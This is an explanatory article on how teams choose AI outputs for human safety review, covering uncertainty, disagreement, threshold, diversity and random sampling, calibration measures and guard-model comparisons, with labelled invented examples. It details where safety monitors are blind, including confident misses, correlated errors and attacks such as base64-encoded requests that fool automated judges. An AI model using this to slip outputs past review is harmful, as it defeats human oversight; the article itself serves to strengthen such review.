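# Sampling bias and unknown unknowns when a model selects outputs for human safety review

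## How a model comes to choose what people review

AI companies use human reviewers to check whether their systems' outputs are safe. A widely used system produces far more text than people can read, so reviewers label a small share of it, and a second model often chooses that share. The general technique is called active learning: a model scores unlabelled data, people label the items it is likely to learn most from, and the model then trains on those labels. Active learning saves a great deal of labour, but it produces a labelled set that does not resemble the data it came from. This matters a lot for safety work because reviewers seldom see the outputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

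### The review loop

An AI system produces outputs, and those that nobody has labelled yet form the pool. A model called a safety classifier gives each output in the pool a score from 0 to 1, which is its estimated probability of being unsafe. A selection rule uses these scores to choose which outputs go to reviewers, up to the review budget (the number of outputs that people can label in one round). Engineers then use the reviewers' labels to retrain the classifier, or to fine-tune the AI system so that it produces fewer unsafe outputs. If they retrain the classifier, its new scores affect the next selection.

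Uncertainty sampling sends reviewers the outputs whose scores are closest to undecided, which is 0.5 for a probability. Disagreement sampling sends them the outputs on which several models give different answers. The reasoning behind both is that a label for an output scored 0.01 will almost always confirm the score, so training on it changes the model little.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which looks for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal information and scores the sample with the latest version of the classifier. Three procedures then select texts from the sample in parallel. The first selects at random, so that part of the labelled data keeps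 the make-up of real traffic. The second selects at random among texts that score above a threshold in some category and are therefore probably undesired. The third uses uncertainty sampling. The team merges the three sets, reweights them for variety and changes the mixture over time. In the paper's experiment, each round scored 500,000 production samples, sent about 2,000 of them (0.4%) to people for labelling and retrained the classifier on the enlarged set. Only the first procedure could select a text with a score near zero.

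Some review loops act on an output before it takes effect. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes decisions one after another, each with a confidence score. A rule either accepts each decision or sends it to an expert, who corrects it if it is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses a separate model to predict how likely a language model's moderation decision is to be wrong, and sends cases to people based on that prediction. The confidence score can also come from a model that wasn't built for the purpose. In one experiment, Gibbs and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, judge each response eight times, and used the share of "safe" votes as the confidence that the response was safe.

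### Why anyone selects

The main argument against random review is that unsafe material is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At the lower rate, three rounds of 2,000 random labels would turn up about one hateful threat, which is too few to train a classifier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similarly low rates, with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages and possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania in about 0.01%. Finding 100 messages of the second kind by random sampling would take about a million labels. These are messages that call for a careful answer, and bad answers to them are rarer still.

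Labeling also takes a lot of expert time. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the same project, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses. The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so a careful process may need more than one opinion per output, which further reduces the number of outputs they can review.

Markov and colleagues compared their mixed strategy with purely random sampling. About 40% of the selected samples carried at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. The classifier trained on the selected samples also improved more in every category, on the same validation set of production traffic. This suggests that a team that reviewed only random samples would get a worse classifier for the same money.

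However, anyone who treated the selected labels as representative of the traffic would wrongly conclude that 40% of it was undesired, roughly twelve times the figure from the random sample.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and blind spots

A wrong rate is fairly easy to notice once someone asks how the sample was chosen, but errors missing from the sample are harder to spot. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) follows earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in dividing a model's errors into known unknowns, which the model makes with low confidence, and unknown unknowns, which it makes with high confidence.

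Their example is an image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Nose shape and whiskers would distinguish the animals, but colour separates them perfectly in this training set, so the model may rely on colour alone. If it does, it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling then skips the picture, because its score is the same as a white cat's, and selects something else for labelling, such as a picture of a grey animal. Disagreement sampling would not necessarily do better, because several models trained on the same pictures could all learn the colour rule and give the same wrong label.

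White dogs also make up a blind spot, which is a group of similar items in which unknown unknowns are common. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the errors caused by skewed training data cluster in this way, and that the available features are good enough to describe the clusters. Finding one white dog helps people find others only if both assumptions hold. If confident errors were scattered at random through the pool, no search method could do better than picking items at random.

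Researchers have to choose a cutoff for "high confidence." Lakkaraju and colleagues used 0.65 in their experiments. With a higher cutoff, fewer errors count as unknown unknowns, even though the model hasn't changed.

Moderation classifiers also make confident errors. Markov and colleagues report that earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier labelled the text "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The classifier made a similar error on the phrase "all immigrants.", and they suspect that it had learned to treat the words themselves as evidence of hate, because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were undesired. These errors are false alarms, but skewed training data can also lead a classifier to label an unsafe output "safe" with high confidence, and an attacker can cause that error deliberately. StrongREJECT, one of the test sets that Gibbs and colleagues use,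 includes attacks that hide a forbidden request behind distracting text or write it in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. People designed these attacks to defeat automated judges. If one succeeds, the judge may make the same error on every output that the attack produces.

### The skew in numbers

An invented example illustrates the skew. A review team can check 5,000 outputs from a pool of 1,000,000. The safety classifier's scores sort the pool into three bands. The team knows how many outputs are in each band but not how many of those are unsafe.

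| Band (invented figures) | Score | Outputs | Unsafe | Unsafe share | Unsafe found: 5,000 reviews in the uncertain band | Unsafe found: 5,000 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident safe | below 0.1 | 960,000 | 1,920 | 0.2% | 0 | 9.6 |
| Uncertain | 0.1 to 0.9 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 30% | 1,500 | 45 |
| Confident unsafe | above 0.9 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 0 | 47.5 |
| Whole pool | | 1,000,000 | 20,420 | about 2% | 1,500 | about 102 |

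The unknown unknowns in this pool are the 1,920 unsafe outputs with scores below 0.1 and the 500 safe outputs with scores above 0.9. Blocking the 500 safe outputs inconveniences users. The 1,920 unsafe outputs are the greater worry for safety, because an output with a low score normally goes out without human review.

The confident safe band also contains one blind spot, a group of 600 similar outputs of which 300 are unsafe. The classifier is wrong about half of this group, but about fewer than two in a thousand of the other outputs in the band. The average hides this difference almost completely, because the band is 99.8% safe to one decimal place with or without the 300 unsafe outputs.

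Suppose the team picks all 5,000 outputs for review from the uncertain band, and they are typical of that band. Reviewers find about 1,500 unsafe outputs. Estimating the pool's unsafe rate from these labels would give 30%, but the true rate is about 2%. Reviewers also find none of the 1,920 unsafe outputs in the confident safe band, which make up more than 9% of all the unsafe outputs in the pool. The team could not tell this pool from one with no unsafe outputs in that band, because both would yield the same 5,000 labels. Retraining on these labels may well improve the classifier for scores between 0.1 and 0.9. It may also change scores in the other bands, for better or worse, but the team would have no labels there to check this.

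Experiments with real models give similar results, though they assume that people review a far larger share of outputs than 5,000 in a million. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and calculated what happens if people review the half on which the model is least confident. For every model, the error rate in the unreviewed half was lower than under random selection, so confidence was informative, but errors remained. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the error rate fell from 17.3% overall to 8.4% in the unreviewed half. With OLMo-2-7B, an open model that missed 54% of the harmful items, 24.7% of the decisions in the unreviewed half were still wrong. These percentages do not carry over to production systems, because real traffic contains much less harmful material than Hu's balanced test set. But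 in production too, review by confidence removes errors only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) looks separately at confident errors in answers to financial questions. When 20% of the answers could be reviewed, selection rules that used only the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confident errors. A random 20% would catch 20% of them on average, so the output-based rules ranged from much worse than chance to slightly better. Rules that read the models' internal states did better, catching 26–40%, but still missed most of the confident errors. Some of these percentages come from small samples, since the evaluation half of one dataset held only 70 to 146 wrong answers.

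Random review reaches confident errors, as Jethava (2019) points out in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, but it takes many labels. In the invented pool, 5,000 random reviews find about 102 unsafe outputs, of which about 10 come from the 1,920 confident errors. That is about one confident error for every 520 labels, while the uncertain band yields an unsafe output for every three or four. Few teams would accept that rate for their whole budget, but many could set aside a random share, which is a part of the budget that goes to outputs drawn at random regardless of score. The labels from this share also let the team measure what the rest of the selection misses.

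Even the full 5,000 random reviews would include, on average, only three of the blind spot's 600 outputs, one or two of them unsafe. About one round in five would include no unsafe output from the blind spot, and reviewers who found one or two would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

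## Choosing a selection rule

A team that reserves part of its review budget for random sampling still needs a rule for selecting the other outputs to review. Rules differ in how many useful labels they produce and in how likely they are to select an unknown unknown. The errors to watch are confident misses, which are unsafe outputs that the safety classifier scores as almost certainly safe. Several popular rules give these outputs no chance of review.

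### Rules based on one model's score

Uncertainty sampling requires a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, and three are in common use. Here, p₁ is the probability of the most likely label and p₂ is that of the next most likely.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the rule picks the highest values.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the rule picks the lowest values.
- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the labels and measured in bits, and the rule picks the highest values.

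With three labels, such as "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe", least confidence, margin sampling and entropy can rank outputs differently. Suppose one output has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin sampling picks the first, because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller (0.01 against 0.15). Least confidence and entropy rank the second output first, because its top probability is lower and its entropy is higher (1.54 bits against 1.07). With only two labels, all three measures are equivalent, as Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) note in *Interpretable Active Learning*, because each ranks outputs by how close the score is to 0.5.

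Entropy also explains why these rules pass over confident misses. It is the average surprise of a label, where a label with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. For an output scored 0.01, the label "safe" would carry 0.0145 bits and the label "unsafe" 6.64 bits. Weighting these by the classifier's own probabilities gives 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits, so the rule puts the output at the bottom of the list. But if the output is in fact unsafe, a reviewer's label would carry the full 6.64 bits, while either label for an output scored 0.5 carries only 1 bit. The rule badly underrates the reviewer's label because it weights the average by the classifier's incorrect score.

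In the previous section's invented pool, a team using uncertainty sampling would have to label the whole uncertain band, which has six times as many outputs as its budget covers, before it reached any output scored below 0.1.

Uncertainty sampling can still find a group of outputs that is missing from the training data if the classifier's predictions for that group are uncertain. Phillips and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and trained a first model only on points from two opposite quadrants. The two missing clusters happened to lie where the model's predictions were uncertain, so uncertainty sampling soon picked points from them and the model's uncertainty there fell. If the first model had given the missing clusters wrong labels with high confidence, uncertainty sampling would not have picked points from them.

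The same problem arises when reviewers compare two responses and their labels train a reward model, which predicts which response people prefer and is then used to train the AI system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that under the standard model of such comparisons, the information in one label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The formula relies on p being correct, so if a reward model predicts the wrong preference with near certainty, the formula will give a low value to the comparison that would correct it.

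### Rules based on several models

Disagreement sampling replaces the single score with a committee of models. Each model votes "safe" or "unsafe", and the simplest measure of disagreement is vote entropy, the entropy of the vote shares: −Σ (V/C) log₂ (V/C), where V is the number of votes for a label and C is the number of models. With five models, vote entropy is 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split and 0 when all agree.

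Votes discard how sure each model was. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a measure that keeps this information. They wanted the label that would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Computing this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate and every possible label. They showed that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which a team can compute from predictions alone:

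mutual information = entropy of the average score − average of the individual entropies

Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) scores each output by taking the committee's overall uncertainty and subtracting its members' average individual uncertainty. The score is high only when the members are confident and contradict one another.

An example with five models scoring one output shows how the measures differ. All values are in bits, and a score of 0.5 counts as the same vote for every model.

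| Scores from the five models | Entropy of average score | Average individual entropy | Mutual information | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Three 0.01, two 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Four 0.01, one 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Four 0.01, one 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| All 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

When all five models score an output 0.5, uncertainty sampling puts it at the top of the queue and BALD puts it at the bottom. The written policy may be ambiguous about such an output, so reviewers would disagree on it. More labels for outputs like this do little to improve the classifier, and Houlsby and colleagues report that rules based on entropy alone can keep selecting such points. It is probably better to clarify the policy, but someone has to see the outputs to do that. A team that adopts BALD should therefore check a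 few of them separately.

Votes discard the models' probabilities. In the fourth row, one model gives "unsafe" some probability but still votes "safe", so vote entropy is zero while mutual information is positive.

If the output in the last row is unsafe, all five models are wrong, and a reader can't tell this from their scores. The output's entropy is 0.08 bits and its disagreement is zero, so neither uncertainty sampling nor disagreement sampling selects it for review. Neither method would select it with five hundred models either, if they all gave it the same score.

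*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that the BALD quantity is the same term that an older method, query by committee, computes as the average divergence of each member from the consensus. Teams without a real committee often imitate one with dropout, which means running a single neural network several times with random parts switched off. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) mentions this practice and also criticizes BALD for measuring uncertainty about the parameters, which is not always uncertainty about the predictions that matter, and for ignoring which inputs the model will receive in use. BALD can therefore rank a strange output that nobody will ever see again above a common one.

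### Why several models make the same mistake

Models trained on the same labels can all learn the same shortcut, such as the colour of the dogs, because training doesn't penalise wrong answers on cases the labels leave out. Retraining from five different random starting points doesn't reliably prevent this, since all five models may still learn that shortcut.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared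 a developer or a base architecture were more likely to agree on errors, but so were more accurate models, even after the researchers had allowed for those factors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages do not apply directly to safety review. Two models that both get a four-option question wrong can still disagree, because it has three wrong answers, but a safe-or-unsafe decision has only one, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A review team therefore needs to know how often its models are wrong about the same output.

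*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an idea of how often this can happen. All 37 models tested gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about three questions, even with an average error rate of 80%. Some of the 160 may just be very hard, and others may have a faulty answer key. The models often chose different wrong options, which a disagreement rule would flag, but all 37 chose the same one on one question, and 36 did on six more. With only two possible labels, all 37 would have agreed on the wrong answer to each of the 160 questions.

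To measure shared failure in its own models, a team can use the measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two classifiers each miss ten unsafe outputs and six of these are the same, 14 outputs get past at least one classifier and the share is 6/14, or 43%. Selecting outputs on which the classifiers disagree would send only the other eight to review. The cases for this calculation have to come from randomly selected outputs, because a sample chosen for disagreement contains few shared errors.

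A more varied committee can still help a great deal. In the table above, one dissenting model among five raises mutual information from 0 to 0.65 bits, enough to move an output from the bottom of the queue to near the top. Suppose the team with the invented pool adds a second model that correctly flags 30% of the 1,920 confident misses but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe outputs in that band. The two models then disagree on about 19,700 outputs, of which 576 are unsafe. If the team uses all 5,000 reviews on a random sample of these disagreements, it finds about 146 confident misses, roughly fifteen times as many as it would by sampling the whole pool at random.

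The two models agree on the other 1,344 confident misses, so this rule cannot find them however large the review budget. If the second model learned from the same labels, these misses may well include the entire blind spot. The gain also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A weak second model disagrees often, but mostly because it is wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the same 5,000 reviews would find about 15 confident misses. The most promising additions are models trained on different data or using different evidence, such as the rules in the financial-questions study that rely on a model's internal states.

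### Selecting above a threshold, and OpenAI's mixture

A third approach picks at random among the outputs that the classifier scores as unsafe, meaning those with scores of at least a threshold t. This produces many unsafe examples, which a classifier for a rare harm badly needs. It also finds one kind of unknown unknown, the confident false alarm. With t = 0.9 in the invented pool, 5,000 reviews would cover half of the confident unsafe band. They would find about 4,750 unsafe outputs and 250 of the 500 false alarms, but no confident misses.

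OpenAI's 2022 production moderation system combined threshold selection with random selection and uncertainty sampling. The classifier scored each text separately for eight categories, and the threshold and uncertainty procedures were applied to each category in turn. Markov and colleagues then reweighted the merged samples by metadata, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of samples, which gave smaller sources a larger share. If one source supplied 10,000 texts and another 100, the ratio between them would shrink from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1.

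The results strongly support active selection. Undesired samples made up 40% of the actively selected data, against 3.4% of the random sample, and the advantage varied by harm, from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats. For self-harm the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, so a round of 2,000 labels would contain about 37 examples instead of two. Careful labelling can't make up for having only two examples to learn from. In *TAR on Social Media*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) applied a review method from civil litigation, where lawyers must find nearly all the relevant documents in a large collection, to content moderation. On two public datasets, active learning cut the cost of moderation by 20% to 55%. A team that rejects active selection gives up gains of this size, and users may see more harmful outputs as a result.

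However, the figures of Markov and colleagues apply to the whole mixture, not to uncertainty sampling alone, and the procedure that picks texts above a threshold probably accounts for much of the 40%. Their test of the resulting classifiers, on about 5,500 texts from production traffic, is also limited. If the team drew these texts at random, the set would have contained about five examples of self-harm and two hateful threats, too few for a reliable comparison in those categories. If the team added extra undesired texts, the result depends on how it found them, and a method based on the classifier's scores would have left out undesired texts that the classifier confidently scored as safe.

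Of the three procedures, only random selection finds texts that the classifier confidently misses, and it finds them slowly. Suppose that a third of the 2,000 labels in a round were random, that 0.09% of texts were self-harm texts, and that the classifier confidently missed one in ten of those. Random selection would then find one such miss about every 17 rounds. The mixture could improve the classifier in every round while leaving the team with almost no evidence about this kind of error.

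The company's checks on its own labellers had a similar gap. For each category, auditors examined ten samples that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 0.5. This method finds labelling mistakes efficiently when undesired text is rare. But a harmful text would appear in neither group if a labeller wrongly passed it and the model gave it a low score.

OpenAI has since replaced the classifier with one based on GPT-4o that handles images as well as text (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, 2024). OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, a document about the new classifier, repeats the 2022 paper's result on synthetic training data and refers readers to that paper for details. This is not enough to show that OpenAI still uses the three selection procedures in their old form.

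### Selecting for variety

Diversity-based selection spreads reviews across different kinds of output. The team first converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) describes one version, the core-set method, which amounts to a known mathematical task called the k-center problem. The method looks for the k outputs that make this quantity as small as possible:

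the largest distance from any output in the pool to the nearest selected output

The formula doesn't use the safety score, so it can select a harmful output that was confidently scored as safe. Such an output is likely to be selected if it is far from all the others, because leaving it out would increase the largest distance between any output and its nearest selected one. If it resembles thousands of harmless outputs, it will probably be skipped, because a similar output has already been selected.

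A simpler version groups the embeddings into clusters and takes the same number of outputs from each. Suppose the team divides its pool of 1,000,000 into 500 clusters and reviews ten outputs chosen at random from each one. If the 600 outputs in the blind spot form their own cluster, reviewers see ten of them, about five of which are unsafe, and that is enough to notice a pattern. Choosing the same 5,000 outputs at random from the whole pool would include about three of the 600. But if the embedding places the blind spot inside a cluster of 6,000 similar texts, reviewers see one output from it on average, which is worse than random selection. An embedding would probably separate an attack written in base64 from other texts, but it might not separate subtly bad advice to a person in distress from good advice, because the two share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

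Markov and colleagues did not try diversity sampling because of the computing cost. Google did use it two years later. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of moderation classifiers whose developers had to reduce about 134,000 texts, most of them synthetic, to 15,000 for labelling. They used a method called Cluster-Margin, which runs in four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every text.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters.
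3. Keep the texts with the smallest values of |p − 0.5|, where p is an existing model's probability that the text violates a policy.
4. Take texts from the clusters in turn until the batch is full.

Plain Cluster-Margin filters texts by uncertainty before making the final selection across clusters, so it would discard a confident miss before sampling from that text's cluster. The ShieldGemma team also kept 10% of the texts with predictions far from 0.5, in case some confident predictions were wrong. This means confident misses can still reach the labelled set.

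The team then divided the same 15,000 texts into 10,500 for training and 4,500 for testing, so the test set was selected in the same way as the training set. It can be used to compare the classifiers on a difficult and varied mixture, but not to measure their error rates on real traffic.

### Random selection and weighted lotteries

Random selection gives every output the same chance of being reviewed, equal to the review budget divided by the size of the pool. In the invented pool, this chance is 0.5% for every output, including confident misses. The rule requires no assumptions about the classifier, the committee or the embedding.

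Other rules fall between random selection and uncertainty sampling. Jethava studied one in which an output's chance of selection is proportional to its entropy raised to a power d. With d = 0, selection is purely random, and as d grows, it approaches ordinary uncertainty sampling. Before computing the entropy, the method mixes a small constant into the classifier's probabilities so that every output keeps some chance of selection. The team also knows the relative chances, which it needs to correct the skew with selection weights later.

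The next table applies these rules to 5,000 reviews of the invented pool. The lottery calculations use an assumed entropy of 0.08 bits for every output in the two confident bands and 0.8 bits for every output in the uncertain band. The figures in the table are averages.

| Rule (invented pool) | Chance of review for a confident miss | Confident misses found | All unsafe outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
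| Uncertainty sampling | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Random among scores above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4,750 |
| Purely random | 0.5% | 9.6 | 102 |
| Lottery, d = 1 | 0.39% | 7.6 | 397 |
| Lottery, d = 2 | 0.13% | 2.5 | 1,143 |
| 80% uncertainty sampling, 20% random | 0.1% | 1.9 | 1,220 |

With d = 1, about three quarters of the lottery's reviews go to the confident safe band, because the band is so large that its small weights add up. With d = 2, the lottery does about as well as a fixed 20% random share. The fixed share is easier for most teams to run because its size does not change when the scores shift. None of these rules finds more than ten of the 1,920 confident misses, so the team needs other methods to collect many examples.

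Jethava also compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on the resulting labels. For each of 22 datasets, he deliberately started from 100 labels with an unrepresentative balance of classes, then ran 30 rounds of 30 labels each. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection on 15 datasets, always by less than two percentage points. It lost on the other seven, including the covtype dataset, where it reached only 55.4% accuracy against 69.5% for random selection. The lottery with d = 1 reached 69.4% on covtype. A rule that was 5% random reached 59.8%, so a small random share did not make up for the bad start. These were general classification tasks with far less imbalance than safety data, where active selection helps much more. Even so, the frequent small gains and occasional large loss are a reason to compare any active rule with a random baseline before relying on it.

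### Ranking by the value of a review

All the rules so far ask how uncertain or how risky an output is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that a team whose aim is to protect users should ask how much harm a review would prevent. An answer may be very likely wrong and yet hard to correct, while a less suspicious one contains a number that a reviewer could fix in seconds. Their score for each answer is

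review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is how serious the error would be, and q is the cost of the review.

The researchers tested the idea on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, after introducing specific errors into half of them. The budget allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value left nearly the same share of wrong answers unreviewed (60.5% and 60.0%), but the risk ranking selected about 43 wrong answers that could be repaired from the available evidence, while the value ranking selected about 102. After repairs, users were still exposed to 88.1% of the wrong answers under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking. In a separate comparison, the researchers held the risk scores fixed and changed only the ranking formula. The value ranking again left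 fewer errors exposed, so the improvement did not come from better detection.

The value ranking selected nearly all the altered numbers for review but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The researchers had rated scope errors as twice as serious as altered numbers, but also as much harder to correct. Despite the gain, more error remained than under the risk ranking when errors were weighted by seriousness. A safety team that copied the formula unchanged could fix many small mistakes and never review a class of serious ones. The experiment also had no human reviewers. The researchers set c and h for each type of error themselves and counted a repair as successful if it followed from the benchmark's data.

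The benchmark provides little evidence about confident misses, since nearly every answer that either ranking selected was wrong. With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the wrong answers must remain unreviewed, and both rankings came close to that minimum. A safety classifier would not detect errors so well on real traffic.

Review value still depends on the risk score. All else being equal, a confident miss with r = 0.01 has a fiftieth of the value of an output with r = 0.5. To match it, the miss would have to be fifty times as serious or take a fiftieth of the effort to check. A fiftyfold difference in seriousness is reasonable for some harms. If a team can identify outputs that risk such harms without using the classifier's score, for instance by their subject or the tools the AI system used, it can give them a high h and so bring some confident misses into review. This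 works only for dangers that somebody has thought of in advance.

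## Checking how often the model is confidently wrong

A team that skips every output scored 0.01 assumes that about one in a hundred of them is unsafe. It can check this only with labels for outputs at that score, and most of those labels have to come from outputs picked for review at random.

### Calibration and its summary measures

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chose, so a score of 0.03 means "safe" with 97% confidence. The classifier is calibrated if 97% of the labels it gives with 97% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

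The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A team sorts labelled outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and n is the total number of outputs. The next table applies the formula to the invented pool, with the three bands as bins. It assumes a score of 0.01 for every output in the confident safe band and 0.99 for every output in the confident unsafe band. The confidence and accuracy in the uncertain band are new assumptions.

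| Band (invented figures) | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident safe | 960,000 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Uncertain | 30,000 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 0.30 |
| Confident unsafe | 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 0.04 |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | | | | 1.11 |

An ECE of 1.11 percentage points is very good, yet this pool contains 1,920 confident misses. Most of the ECE comes from the confident safe band, where the classifier is more accurate than its confidence implies. ECE counts this underconfidence the same way as overconfidence. If the blind spot's 300 unsafe outputs were safe, the classifier would make fewer errors, but its ECE would rise slightly, to 1.14.

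Two other measures calculate an error for each output separately, then average the errors. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. For an unsafe output, a score of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the Brier total and 0.69 to the NLL total. A score of 0.01 adds 0.98 and 4.6, and a score of 0.0001 adds 1.00 and 9.2. NLL therefore penalizes extremely confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does.

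A team can also count the predictions that are wrong at over 90% confidence. The invented pool has 2,420 of them, which is 0.24% of all outputs, 0.25% of the confident predictions and 19% of the classifier's 12,920 errors. Papers use all three denominators, so a reader has to check which one a figure uses before comparing it with another. Counting confident misses and confident false alarms separately also helps.

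### Errors within the stated rate and errors beyond it

A calibrated classifier that is 99% confident is still wrong 1% of the time. At that rate, 9,600 of the 960,000 outputs in the confident safe band would be unsafe and go out without review. The invented classifier lets through only 1,920, so the band as a whole shows no sign of overconfidence. To reduce the number further, the team would need a more accurate classifier or more review, because better calibration alone does not correct any labels.

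At 99% confidence, the blind spot's 600 outputs should contain six unsafe ones, but they contain 300, fifty times as many. The other 959,400 outputs in the band should contain about 9,594 unsafe ones but contain only 1,620. An excess like the blind spot's usually has a fixable cause, such as a learned shortcut or a new attack. But a calibration check that sorts outputs by score puts both groups in the same bin, where the larger group's low rate of unsafe outputs hides the excess.

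The team can repeat the check within groups it can name, such as languages, topics or types of user. This will not reveal groups nobody has thought of, which the search methods described later are meant to find.

### Guard models

Safety classifiers built from language models are often called guard models. An early study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), found that these models are overconfident, especially when users try to trick them or when the responses come from an unfamiliar model. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as part of the motivation for a new design, LLaDA-Guard, and compares the calibration of 13 guard models.

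Most guard models read a text and predict a one-word verdict. LLaDA-Guard is instead given a label and predicts hidden words in the text. It does this once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". The difference between the hidden words' log-likelihoods under the two labels is the safety score, and a standard formula turns it into a probability.

The models were tested on seven datasets held out of LLaDA-Guard's training. One of these, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

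| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9%, 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5%, 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1%, 23.8% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5%, 30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4%, 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2%, 26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3%, 65.4% | 0.63 |

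LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), though it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. The variation across datasets matters more to a review team. Every model in the table had an ECE at least eight times as high on its worst dataset as on its best, so a published average is a poor guide to how well calibrated a guard model will be on a particular company's traffic.

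NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than three times as high. This suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some of its errors with extreme confidence, and uncertainty sampling would reach those errors last. A team that looked only at ECE would see little difference between the two models.

Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident error rate, which they define as the share of all test examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. They plotted it against ECE. LLaDA-Guard was low on both measures, and Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both. The other strong classifiers that predict a verdict directly, including WildGuard, did worse on at least one.

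Part of the reason seems to be that the models rely on shortcuts. When the researchers revealed prompts a little at a time, the verdict models often jumped from low confidence to near certainty at a single suspicious fragment, such as "credit card details". In another test, the researchers attached the same safe response first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

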